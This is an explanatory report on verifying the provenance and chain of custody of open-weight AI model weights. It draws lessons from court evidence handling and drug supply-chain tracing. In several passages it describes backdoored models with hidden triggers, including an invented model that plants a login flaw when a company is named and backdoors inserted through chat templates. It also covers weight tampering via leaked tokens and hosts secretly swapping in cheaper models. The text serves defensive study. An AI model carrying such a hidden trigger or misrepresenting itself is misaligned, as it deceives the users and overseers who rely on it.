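# Verifiable provenance for AI model weights as they change hands

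## What passes from hand to hand, and what a record of it can prove

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training. The software combines them with whatever the user types in. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run the model, copy it, shrink it or train it further. Many developers let anyone download these files, and their models are called open-weight. Users usually get them from a hub, a site that hosts models for download. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held over 2.1 million models when *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the main hubs.

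Nobody can look at a model's several billion weights and see whose they are or whether someone has changed a few, so a recipient has to rely on records and tests. A model's provenance is the record of where it came from, who has held it and what they did to it. A chain of custody is a stricter, unbroken record of who held the model, when, and in what condition each holder passed it on. An open-weight model usually comes with some provenance, if only a web page that names the developer, but a chain of custody is much rarer.

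### The parts of a release

A model release, which people often call "the weights", is a folder that holds the weight files and a number of much smaller files. About two months after the first upload, the file list of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, an open-weight model on Hugging Face, showed fifteen weight files of four to five gigabytes each, about 65 gigabytes in total. A two-kilobyte configuration file gives the shape of the network, and a 177-byte file holds default settings for producing text. The tokenizer (28 megabytes) cuts text into the pieces that the model works on, and the chat template (17 kilobytes) lays out a conversation in the format that the model learned in training. The folder also has a licence, a usage policy and a README file that serves as the model card, the developer's own description of the model.

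The small files released with the weights can also change what a model does. A chat template is a short program that runs every time someone uses the model, before the model receives the user's words. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed models' behavior by editing only the template. Some releases include more code. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ships its V4 Pro model with a folder of Python scripts instead of a chat template. A check that covers only the weight files would miss changes to these files.

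Three file formats are common for model weights. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, is a short header followed by raw numbers. Its designers built it so that opening a file could not run code, and it was the default format on the Hugging Face hub by 2026 (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*). GGUF, released in August 2023, packs weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template into one file. It is the usual format for quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that they run on smaller machines. Pickle, the oldest of the three, is Python's general way of saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out on loading, and Python's *pickle* documentation warns that a malicious file can run any code.

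*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. Switching to a newer format doesn't fully solve the problem. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in tools that advertise safe loading, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code, and concluded that no file format can guarantee safety by itself. Even a file that is safe to open can contain the wrong weights.

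### From developer to buyer

Suppose a developer trains a model called Tern and uploads it to a hub in safetensors format, at full precision. (Tern is invented, but the steps below are common.) A bank keeps an internal copy of the hub's files, called a mirror, so that its staff don't have to download models from the open internet. Up to this point, every holder should have passed on the same bytes.

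Then a volunteer downloads Tern, quantizes it and uploads the result as a GGUF file under their own account. Developers mostly leave this work to others. As of April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, and GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* is one such third-party copy.

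Copies can also be made from other copies. *gpt-oss-120b*, uploaded by the Hugging Face user 66ton99, is a version of OpenAI's model for MLX, a framework for Apple computers. The uploader says they took the weights from a GGUF copy by LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, and repacked them as safetensors. By that account, the weights passed through OpenAI, LM Studio and the uploader before reaching the user. Hugging Face's automatic label lists this copy at 19 billion weights, although the model has well over 100 billion. The counter probably treated packed groups of weights as single numbers, but a newcomer who relied on the label would think this was a different model.

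A small company takes Tern, trains it further on insurance claims (fine-tuning), and sells the result as Tern Claims. A hosting company runs Tern Claims on its own machines and charges by use. Its customers send text and get text back, but never see the model's files. Finally, a large insurer buys the small company and receives the weights on a drive, along with a folder of documents about them.

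*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, divides these parties into producers, distributors and consumers, and notes that anyone who makes a derived model is both a consumer and a producer. These double roles cause the difficulty. A hub or mirror should not alter a file, so any difference is a bad sign, but a quantizer or fine-tuner alters the weights on purpose. It is therefore useless for the insurer at the end of the chain to ask whether anyone has changed the weights since the developer released them, because someone has, and the change was intended.

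### Three things that can be wrong

A tampered model is one that someone changed without authority after its release. The intruder may need only a password. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite a search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. Anyone with the token of Tern's developer could replace a weight file without changing how the download page looks.

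A backdoored model has hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A backdoored Tern might write sound code unless a comment in the code names a certain company, in which case it would leave a security flaw in the login check.

A mislabeled model is one that somebody names or sells as a different model. Impostors on Hugging Face have made their uploads look like the work of well-known organizations, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. The hosting company could mislabel a model less visibly, by answering some customers with a smaller, cheaper model while billing them for Tern Claims.

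One file can have several of these faults, and each can occur alone. A backdoor, for example, can exist without tampering. If a dishonest employee of the developer added it during training, the genuine, unaltered Tern contains the backdoor, and so does every faithful copy.

### Hash, signature, attestation, audit trail

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. HAVAL, a hash function from 1992, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 digits and letters that begin b89c551c. Changing the d of "dog" to a c gives a hash that begins 60983bb8. The two hashes don't look alike, so comparing them doesn't show how big the change was or where it happened. In 2004, cryptographers found different inputs with the same HAVAL hash, which would let a forger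 swap one for the other. Publishers now use stronger functions such as SHA-256, for which no one is known to have found such inputs.

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. An intruder who can replace a file on a download page can usually also replace the hash shown beside it.

Tern's developer computes the hash of every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest. If the chat template differs by one character from the file the developer signed, the check fails, wherever the copy came from. If the check passes, the recipient knows that the holder of a certain key vouched for exactly these files. The recipient has to find out some other way whether that key belongs to Tern's developer and whether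 it has been stolen.

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file or where a program ran, tied to the file's hash. The volunteer could attest that this GGUF file was made from that release of Tern, using a certain program and settings. The Coalition for Secure AI says a recipient should first decide whether to trust the signer, then check the signature, then believe the contents, and trust the signer less if the contents turn out to be false. The signature establishes who made the statement and prevents anyone from rewording it later, but the statement can still be a lie.

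Most of the information that accompanies a model today proves even less, because nobody has signed it. The GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides fields for the author, the person who quantized the model and the name of the parent model, and recommends them for tracing where a file came from. The fields are optional, and anyone can type anything into them. Model cards have the same weakness. As Meiklejohn and colleagues put it, readers must take them at face value, since nothing stops a publisher from lying.

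An audit trail is the time-ordered record of every access, copy and change. Hugging Face keeps a partial one, the history of changes to each repository. The history of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 17 entries after two months, including edits to the chat template and the text-generation settings made after the weights were uploaded. These were ordinary corrections, but they mean that two people who downloaded "gpt-oss-120b" a few weeks apart may have different releases with identical weights. The history doesn't cover what happens after a download, so what the bank or the volunteer did with their copies would appear only in their own logs, if they keep any.

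### Four claims

A seller who calls a model "verified" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

| Claim | What it would mean for Tern | What kind of tool speaks to it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | These are the same bytes that the developer released | A hash, compared with a value from a trusted source |
| Origin | Tern's developer released them | A signature, and a public log in which the developer can notice false ones |
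| Derivation | Tern Claims is Tern with further training on insurance claims | An attestation; re-derivation (repeating the step and checking that the output is identical bit for bit); a comparison of the two sets of weights |
| Behaviour | Tern Claims handles claims as its documents describe and has no hidden trigger | Tests of the running model |

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim, which cover integrity, provenance (here, derivation) and properties such as a test score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A". That phrase includes origin, which should be listed separately because it can be false even when the other claims are true. For example, a stranger could upload an exact copy of Tern under an account whose name is one letter off the developer's. The hashes would match the developer's and the model would work as it should. The harm would come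 with the next version, which the bank's mirror would fetch automatically from the stranger.

The volunteer's quantized copy, by contrast, fails the integrity check against the developer's manifest even if the volunteer was honest. The recipient needs evidence that the copy was derived from Tern. A signature from the volunteer shows who made the copy and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show that the copy was made from Tern.

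The claims buyers care about most concern a model's behaviour, which cryptographic tools do not verify. The Coalition for Secure AI concedes that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and adds that a producer can sign test results along with the model. This usefully ties the score to particular files. But a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and whoever plants a backdoor picks a trigger that nobody is likely to try. Good behaviour also proves little about the other claims, because a different model that handles insurance claims equally well would pass the same tests.

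The hosting company's customers can check the least, because they have no file to hash. They can directly examine only one of the four claims, the one about behaviour. They have to trust the company on the other three, unless its machines can produce an attestation of which files they loaded.

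## How courts decide that evidence has not been altered

Courts have long dealt with evidence that, like model weights, passes through many hands. A bag of white powder that a police officer finds on a suspect goes to an evidence room and a laboratory before a jury sees it, perhaps a year later, and it looks much like any other bag of white powder. The prosecution has to connect the bag in the courtroom with the one the officer found. US courts rely on a chain of custody for this, which consists of paperwork and testimony from people who handled the item.

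### From the police car to the courtroom

The evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) came from the back of a police car. Officers noticed their passengers fidgeting on the way to the station, searched the car afterwards, and found a plastic bag containing 19 smaller bags hidden in the partition between the seats.

An officer who collects a physical item as evidence writes down where and when they found it, then seals it in a bag or envelope with tape that tears visibly if anyone opens it. They usually put their initials across the tape. A label gives the case number, item number, date and officer's name. From then on, everyone who hands over or receives the item should sign and date the record. Between handovers, the item stays in a locked room.

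The powder went to a state laboratory in Massachusetts. *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory* (Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, 2014) later described the laboratory's routine. Staff entered each sample's control number in a computer database and a paper logbook. To release a sample to a chemist, an evidence officer scanned its barcode, and both of them initialed the logbook. The chemist was supposed to check that the numbers agreed. The chemist then tested the sample, signed a certificate of the result before a notary, and returned the sample. When a police officer came to collect it, that officer and the evidence officer both signed a pickup sheet.

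At trial, a lawyer shows the item to a witness and asks whether they recognize it. Witnesses aren't always sure. In *United States v. Summers*, a federal case that depended partly on a jacket, one officer said the exhibit looked like the coat the defendant had been wearing, and two others were more certain. Not everyone on the custody form has to testify. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court held that defendants may question the analysts whose certificates the prosecution uses, but added that this right did not extend to everyone whose testimony might help establish the chain of custody. A Texas appeals court quoted that passage in *Constantino Torres v. The State of Texas*.

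### What the rules require

The Federal Rules of Evidence bind only the federal courts, but many states have similar rules. Under part (a) of *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, the side that offers an item must present enough evidence to support a finding that the item "is what the proponent claims it is". The judge need only believe that a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts the rules, calls this a low standard.

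The proof required depends on the item. For a pistol, testimony from an officer who wrote down the serial number may be enough. Powder has no serial number and is easy to swap, so the prosecution usually needs to prove the whole chain of custody.

Rule 901 then lists examples of sufficient evidence. One of them, 901(b)(9) in the U.S. Code (2011), covers the output of a machine or procedure. A party can describe the process and show that it gives accurate results. The committee had X-rays and computers in mind.

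A witness still had to come to court and describe the process, even when nobody disputed it. At the 2013 court-martial of the soldier Chelsea Manning, the judge would admit a capture of an old WikiLeaks page only if the archive's custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to vouch for it. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, uses this case to explain why the committee wrote Rules 902(13) and 902(14), which took effect in December 2017 and let a written certificate replace the witness. Rule 902(13) applies to records that an electronic system generates, such as a server's log of visitors, and Rule 902(14) applies to data copied from a device or file. Some states have adopted similar rules, including Arkansas in January 2026, through its Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rule 902 of the Arkansas Rules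 of Evidence* (2026).

Rule 902(14) refers to "a process of digital identification" rather than to hashes, which leaves room for later methods. The committee explains in its notes, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, that in practice this means a hash, and it accepts equal hashes as reliable evidence of an exact copy. A qualified person certifies that they compared the hashes and found them equal. The certificate must contain everything the person would have had to say on the stand, and it must be made under oath or its equivalent, so a false one can lead to prosecution. The other side must get written notice before the trial and a chance to inspect the evidence, and it may need time to hire its own expert.

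A certificate establishes only that evidence is authentic. In the notes' example, a certificate establishes that a spreadsheet came from a certain computer, but the opponent can still argue that its figures are unreliable.

### A seized disk

Suppose police seize a laptop at nine in the morning. At four in the afternoon, a technician connects its disk through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the disk but not change it. The technician then makes an image, a single file that reproduces every bit on the disk, including the remains of deleted files. The technician hashes the disk and the image, gets the same value for both, and writes it on the custody form. The technician then stores the image and makes one copy for the prosecution's examiner and another for the defense's. A year later, just before the trial, someone hashes the stored image and both copies and compares the results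 with the value on the form.

| Stored image | Copy A | Copy B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 | All three are the same as the image made at four o'clock |
| 7c41 | 7c41 | Different | Copy B changed, or the copying went wrong; the technician can make a new one |
| Different | 7c41 | 7c41 | The stored image changed after the copying; either copy can replace it |
| All three give the same new value | | | The image changed before the copying, or the value on the form is wrong |

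The bottom row shows why every copy should be compared with the earliest recorded value. If the examiners had checked their copies only against the stored image, all of them would have matched.

A hash mismatch proves only that the bits differ. The cause could be a planted incriminating file, a failing disk, or an examiner who opened the copy with a program that updated a file's date. If the technician also hashed each file on the image at the start, examiners can find out which files changed. Examiners avoid re-hashing the laptop's own disk when they can, because some solid-state disks automatically erase deleted data when they have power, which would cause a mismatch even if nobody had touched the disk.

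Even when everything matches, as in the top row, the defendant can still say that somebody else put the files on the laptop, according to the committee's notes. The files may also be false. The *Judicature* article gives the example of a woman who sues over leg injuries. The defendant's lawyers produce a photograph of her dancing, taken from her ex-husband's phone, and she says that he faked it in Photoshop. If he did, a copy of the fake would still have the same hash as the file on his phone.

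A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so it doesn't cover the seven hours between nine and four. If an officer switched the laptop on at noon and added a file, that file is in the image and was included in the hash that begins 7c41, so every later check will match. For those seven hours, the court has only the custody form and the word of the people who had the laptop.

The form also needs protection, because anyone who controls both the stored image and the only copy of the form can replace both. The simplest precaution is to give the value to the other side on the day of the seizure.

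The Government Publishing Office's electronic copy of the rules carries a digital signature with the same limit. The office attests that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated", so a printing error made before then would also be in the signed copy.

### Why a gap rarely keeps evidence out

If a custody form lacks a signature for one weekend, the judge will probably still admit the evidence. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, set out the usual approach in United States v. Vitrano. The government must show that an exhibit is in substantially the same condition as at the time of the crime. Courts presume that the police did not tamper with an exhibit in their custody unless there is evidence that they did. Gaps in the chain of custody affect the weight of the evidence, meaning how far the jury should rely on it, but not whether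 the jury may see it.

This follows from the low standard in Rule 901(a). A reasonable jury could still conclude that the bag is the same one despite one unsigned weekend, so the judge admits it, and the defense can raise the gap with the jury. Excluding evidence for every missing signature would also throw out a lot of sound evidence, because busy people forget to sign things. An opponent can't keep evidence out just by saying that somebody could have tampered with it. According to the *Judicature* article, a speculative possibility of falsification is no basis for objecting to electronic evidence.

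AI may change this a little. The advisory committee has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. An opponent would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an item was fabricated. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is more than Rule 901 normally requires. In May 2026 the committee held the draft in reserve because few courts had encountered the problem. In a survey, only fifteen judges reported dealing with deepfake issues. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are now moving towards shelving the judiciary's wider work on AI.

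The presumption in favor of the police is reasonable if most custodians are honest and the dishonest ones leave traces. But the opponent needs evidence of tampering to overcome the presumption, and the custodian holds most of that evidence.

### The chemist who signed the certificates

Annie Dookhan became a chemist in 2003 at the Hinton laboratory in Boston, the laboratory that tested Melendez-Diaz's powder. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) describes what investigators established, partly from her confession. For two to three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. At least a few times, she had contaminated negative samples to make them test positive. She had also removed samples from the evidence locker against the rules, put false dates in the logbook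 and forged an evidence officer's initials.

A perfect custody record would not have exposed most of Dookhan's misconduct. When she had properly signed out a sample, the record correctly named her as its holder but did not show what she did at her bench. Testimony didn't help either, because she testified about substances she had not properly tested.

But there were warning signs. In 2005 she analyzed 8,777 samples, while the next most productive chemist averaged 3,640 a year. The laboratory's database would not let an officer scan a sample back into the safe unless someone had scanned it out, so officers could detect an unrecorded removal when the sample came back. The Inspector General found that when this happened, officers tended to assume a colleague had already scanned the sample in, and put it back on the shelf. When a chemist's name was missing from the database, a supervisor blamed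 a computer glitch and the officers typed the name in by hand.

The Inspector General's staff later reviewed the records for 2006 to 2012 and found 769 samples for which the chemist had not initialed the logbook. Another 196 had been tested by a chemist, although neither the logbook nor the database showed a transfer to one. Dookhan had taken 120 of those 196 in two batches in May and June 2011. Most of the other gaps were probably honest mistakes, but they made her removals harder to notice. Nobody had checked the contents of the safe against the records for ten years.

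According to the Boston Bar Association's *Drug Lab Crisis Task Force Report* (2022), managers at first did nothing even when a co-worker reported that Dookhan had not signed out samples and seemed to have forged initials. They took her off testing in June 2011. The state closed the laboratory in August 2012, and she pleaded guilty the next year.

By then her work had potentially affected over 40,000 cases, and nobody could sort the good results from the bad. Dookhan herself said she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. Many of the defendants had pleaded guilty, so no jury had weighed the gaps in the record. In April 2017 the court dismissed 21,587 cases (*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases*, 2017). New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union called it the largest single dismissal of convictions in US history.

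### What carries over to weights

Three habits would be easy to adopt for Tern, the invented model. Each holder can name a person responsible for the files, instead of recording only "the bank". The giver and the receiver can both log each handover, with the date and the hashes of every file in the release. The developer can take the first hashes as soon as training ends, before the upload, and leave them with someone who has no access to the files. The Hinton laboratory had two sets of records and still missed Dookhan's removals for years, so somebody also has to compare the entries and investigate any discrepancies.

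Tampering is easier to detect in model weights than in powder. A chemist uses up part of a sample to test it, and a contaminated bag looks like any other, whereas anyone can hash a model file again with little effort. If a dishonest employee at the bank altered Tern, the file would fail the next check unless the employee could also alter the recorded hashes. Hashing can't detect false reports, however, because someone who claims to have run safety tests on Tern without running them leaves the files unchanged.

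Two parts of court practice transfer poorly to model weights. In court, every copy of a disk should be identical to the first image, but in Tern's case the volunteer and the small company change the weights on purpose. Each changed version needs a new hash, which can reveal only later changes. The opposing party in a court case also has a reason to look for problems with the evidence, advance notice of it and the right to question witnesses. Somebody who downloads a model from a hub usually has none of these, although the insurer could ask for some of them in its purchase contract.

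Above all, the developer takes the first hash only after months of training, so it can't reveal tampering during those months. A backdoor added then would be part of the hashed files, just as the file added at noon is part of the laptop's image.

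## How medicine packs are numbered and traced

Everyone who handles a piece of court evidence, such as a bag of powder or a laptop, can sign a form, but a drug company ships millions of packs that look alike, and pharmacists have no time to trace each one by hand. To address this, the United States passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013, which requires manufacturers to put a different number on every pack of prescription medicine and every seller to pass on information about the sale. Like someone who downloads a model, a pharmacist who receives a sealed bottle cannot tell by looking whether the contents are right.

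### The number and the sales data

Each medicine pack carries a product identifier, which the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines as having four parts: a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. The product code identifies the drug, its strength and the pack size. The serial number has up to 20 letters and digits. The lot number identifies a production batch, so many packs share it. All four parts appear in print and in a square barcode. The product code and serial number together identify a single pack, which is the smallest unit the manufacturer intends to sell to a pharmacy, such as a bottle of 30 tablets.

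Suppose a manufacturer sells a bottle to a wholesaler, which sells it to a pharmacy. At or before each sale, the seller must give the buyer transaction information and a transaction statement. The transaction information lists the product, the lot, the number of containers, the date, the seller and the buyer. In the transaction statement, the seller makes seven declarations, including that it is authorized to trade, that it bought from someone who is, and that it has not knowingly given false information.

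The act originally required a third item, the transaction history, which listed every earlier sale back to the manufacturer. People in the trade call the three items a "T3" or a pedigree. Sellers could provide them on paper, with lot numbers and quantities but not necessarily the bottles' serial numbers.

Under the act's second phase, sellers must exchange the data electronically and list the product identifier of every pack. The history no longer travels with the goods. Instead, each company keeps records of its own purchases and sales, and officials or a company investigating a suspect pack can request these records to reconstruct the chain. This should make forgery harder because each earlier owner supplies its own part of the record, whereas a forger could write a whole paper history alone.

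Companies may trade only with authorized trading partners. To be authorized, a manufacturer must be registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. Wholesalers and pharmacies need a valid licence, usually from a state.

Tracing ends at the pharmacy. Giving medicine to a patient on prescription doesn't count as a transaction under the act, so nobody has to mark the pack's number as used.

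### What happens to a suspect pack

A company that has reason to believe a pack is counterfeit, stolen or diverted (taken out of the lawful supply chain) must quarantine it, keeping it apart from stock for sale, and then investigate. It can ask the manufacturer to verify the pack's identifier, and under the U.S. Code the manufacturer normally has 24 hours to answer whether the identifier matches one it issued. A pharmacy has to check only three of the suspect packs or 10 percent of them, whichever is more, so 20 bottles out of a suspect batch of 200.

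If the investigation shows that the pack is illegitimate, the company has 24 hours to tell the FDA and the trading partners that may have received such packs. It also has to take the pack out of circulation and keep a sample for testing. Genuine tablets can be illegitimate too, because the legal definition includes diverted medicine and medicine sold through a fraudulent transaction.

A "yes" from the manufacturer proves only that it once put this number on a pack of this product. The pack in the pharmacist's hand could still be a copy with the same number, the original bottle with different tablets in it, or a bottle that another pharmacy gave to a patient last month. The act also doesn't require anyone to verify ordinary stock. Companies mainly have to verify serial numbers on suspect packs and on returned stock that a manufacturer or wholesaler wants to sell again.

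### Deadlines

The act required electronic tracing of each pack from November 27, 2023. Companies were not ready, and the FDA postponed the deadline in stages. Manufacturers and repackagers had to comply from May 2025, wholesalers from August and larger pharmacies from November, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*. At an FDA meeting in September 2025, many pharmacies reported that suppliers sent them incomplete or inaccurate data and were slow to correct it.

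Small pharmacies have until November 27, 2027, to comply, according to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. A pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The exemption can also cover their suppliers, and nobody has to apply for it. The FDA granted it because the agency has not finished a study of whether small pharmacies can get and afford the technology. The act required that study by May 2022, and the FDA was asking pharmacies to complete the survey for it by September 22, 2026.

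### The European system

The European Union requires packs to be checked mainly at the two ends of the supply chain, under Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/161, which has applied in most member states since February 2019. Before a manufacturer releases a pack for sale, it uploads the pack's number to a central European hub, which passes it to databases in the countries where the pack may be sold. The pack also carries a seal or similar device that shows whether someone has opened it.

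When a pharmacist dispenses the pack, they scan it, and the national database cancels its number if the number is active. If the number is unknown or already cancelled, the system raises an alert and the pharmacist may not hand over the pack. Wholesalers check returned packs and packs that come from anyone other than the manufacturer or its appointed distributors. Serial numbers must be random enough that a forger has less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a valid one.

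The European databases don't record every sale between wholesalers, so they are less useful for finding out how a fake entered the supply chain. But pharmacies check every pack they dispense, whether or not anyone suspects a fake, and each number works only once. The system also produces false alarms, for example when a pharmacist scans the same pack twice or a manufacturer uploads its numbers late.

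### Safe Chain's forged histories

Two brothers, Charles and Patrick Boyd, ran Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland wholesaler that sold HIV medicines to pharmacies across the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, they bought from at least five black-market suppliers. One supplier testified that he bought bottles from patients on the street, took off the pharmacy labels and shipped the bottles in cardboard boxes, some of which he had found in the trash.

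Many of these bottles contained the manufacturer's own medicine, but some did not. Gilead Sciences, which makes the HIV medicines Biktarvy and Descovy, examined several bottles that Safe Chain had sold. In its *Second Amended Complaint* (Gilead Sciences, 2021), it alleged that somebody had emptied genuine bottles, refilled them with other tablets and glued on a replica of the foil seal. The most common replacement was quetiapine, an antipsychotic. One patient testified that he took it unknowingly and lost consciousness for 24 hours.

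Safe Chain was part of a larger trade. The distributors that Gilead sued had sold 85,247 bottles with counterfeit papers over two years, according to *Gilead Announces Actions to Remove Counterfeit HIV Medications from U.S. Supply Chain* (Gilead Sciences, 2022). *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients*, by the Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, puts the bottles' alleged value at more than $250 million. The Justice Department proved at trial that the Boyds' share was more than 28,000 bottles, bought for over $92.8 million between April 2020 and September 2021.

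Bottles bought on the street come without the required papers, so Safe Chain and its suppliers made them up. One set, *Olympia Pharmacy Invoices* (Flowers, 2020), which a Safe Chain employee attached to an email, covers 17 bottles of Descovy from a single lot. It traces them from Gilead to Drogueria Betances, a distributor in Puerto Rico, then to a Connecticut company called Gentek, to Safe Chain, and finally to a pharmacy in Los Angeles. In the same email chain, the employee promises to send papers for some other bottles on the invoice once Boulevard 9229, a supplier in Queens, has sent its own, although the act required the papers at or before the sale.

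The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum and Response to Defendants' Objections* (2026) cites testimony by Boulevard's Peter Khaim that Charles Boyd taught him how to fill in the forms line by line. The forms included the standard declaration that the seller had not knowingly provided false information.

### How Gilead's answers exposed the papers

On October 5, 2020, Safe Chain asked Gilead to verify some Biktarvy and sent a history for five bottles it had bought from Boulevard. According to the history, Gilead had sold them in September 2018 to Rochester Drug Co-Op, which sold them to a pharmacy, which sold them to Boulevard two years later. Gilead replied on October 9 that this did not match its records. A letter from Gilead describes the exchange. Safe Chain's lawyer forwarded the letter to a colleague, and it became a trial exhibit titled *Safe Chain Response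 to Gilead Letter of Nov 23* (Rumore, 2020).

Gilead said in that letter that it had judged only the paper. It could not say whether the bottles were genuine, because it didn't know whether Safe Chain had any bottles that went with the paper. If Safe Chain did have them, Gilead said, it should quarantine them. Gilead added that, under the act, Safe Chain should also have told the FDA.

The verification worked, but although Safe Chain quarantined some bottles, it kept buying from Boulevard despite Gilead's answer to its question. Three weeks after that answer, Adam Brosius emailed his partners, the Boyds, that he had told the sales team "blvd" was "back in play". *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (Partnership for Safe Medicines, 2026) reproduces the email.

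Gilead also wanted the papers for three bottles with the wrong tablets that Safe Chain had bought from Gentek. It asked at least five times for the first bottle's papers, and Safe Chain sent all three sets in February 2021. According to the papers, Gilead had sold the medicine to Drogueria Betances, one of its 16 authorized distributors for HIV medicines, and Betances had sold it to Gentek. But Gilead had never sold those lots to Betances, and Betances told Gilead that Gentek was not a customer.

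A pharmacy in Maryland had kept the papers Safe Chain supplied with two of these bottles. They should have matched the ones Gilead received, but they showed a direct sale from Gilead to Gentek, with no date. The pharmacy's file dated from January 8, the day Safe Chain sold it the bottles, while Gilead's dated from February 19, three days before Safe Chain sent it. According to Gilead, Safe Chain had realized that the first version was obviously false and written a better one. The change was discovered by comparing copies held by different people. Investigators give the other side the hash of a seized disk early so that later changes can be detected in the same way.

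A forger who can resubmit a rejected document can use each rejection to improve the next version. Another supplier, Synergy, gave Safe Chain a false history, and Safe Chain's compliance staff contacted the distributor named in it. The distributor said the document was false and that it would report it to the FDA. Staff also objected to a second version. Patrick Boyd then dealt with Synergy directly until a third version passed, and Safe Chain went on to buy more than $6.7 million of HIV drugs from Synergy, according to the Justice Department's sentencing memorandum.

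The rule about authorized partners did not stop the trade either. Gilead alleged that four of Safe Chain's suppliers lacked the licences or registrations they needed, which anyone could have checked in seconds in a public FDA database. For one of them, Safe Chain allegedly routed sales on paper through a licensed Texas wholesaler, which received up to $1,500 an order. Safe Chain's purchase orders listed the payment as a "PASS THROUGH FEE".

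Pharmacies had some chance of noticing the forgeries. Gilead publishes the names of its authorized distributors, and many of the forged histories began with a sale to a company that wasn't on the list. Safe Chain also sold below the list price that Gilead charges its own distributors, so the medicine had supposedly become cheaper as it passed through more hands. But proving that a history was false could take a lot of work. A witness from ViiV, another maker of HIV drugs, compared about 87 pages of histories with her company's sales records one by one and found no match.

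Gilead sued in July 2021, and Safe Chain settled for $2.7 million in February 2024. Prosecutors brought criminal charges that June. A jury convicted the brothers on October 29, 2025, of conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documents, among other crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. In March 2026 a judge sentenced Charles Boyd to 20 years in prison and Patrick Boyd to 18. Brosius had pleaded guilty and received 97 months. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' page *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* listed the case as under appeal in April 2026.

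### Would a serial check have caught them?

In most cases, a US verification request for a Safe Chain bottle's serial number would probably have come back positive. The criminals bought real bottles partly to get real serial numbers, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication reached U.S. pharmacies—and patients*. Gilead had issued those numbers, and nobody had cancelled them when the first patient collected the medicine. The sales history revealed the fraud, because Gilead could compare it with its own records.

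A European pharmacist would probably have received an alert. The first pharmacy would have cancelled the number when it dispensed the bottle, so the second pharmacy's scan would have failed. The scheme could have avoided the alert only with bottles that the first pharmacy had failed to scan.

The new US data would help too. Before, a forged history could say that 17 bottles of a lot came from Betances without identifying each one, and Gilead had to look for a matching sale. Now the data must identify each bottle, so Gilead can look up who bought it first. If a forger names the true first buyer, that buyer's records still won't show the next sale in the forged history. AmerisourceBergen, a large authorized distributor, used its own data in this way to confirm that drugs sold by another company Gilead sued had never passed through its facilities, as BioSpace reports in *Gilead Alleges $250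 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. All of these checks still depend on a buyer who wants to know whether the history is true.

### Counterfeit Ozempic

Ozempic is a diabetes injection pen made by Novo Nordisk. Counterfeit pens have reached the lawful US supply chain at least three times since 2023, and the FDA's collected alerts (2025) show that the fakes were numbered in different ways.

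By December 2023, the FDA had seized thousands of units. It told people to avoid packs with lot number NAR0074 and serial number 430834149057. It named only one serial number, so many of the packs probably carried the same one. Tests showed that the needles, labels, leaflets and cartons were fake.

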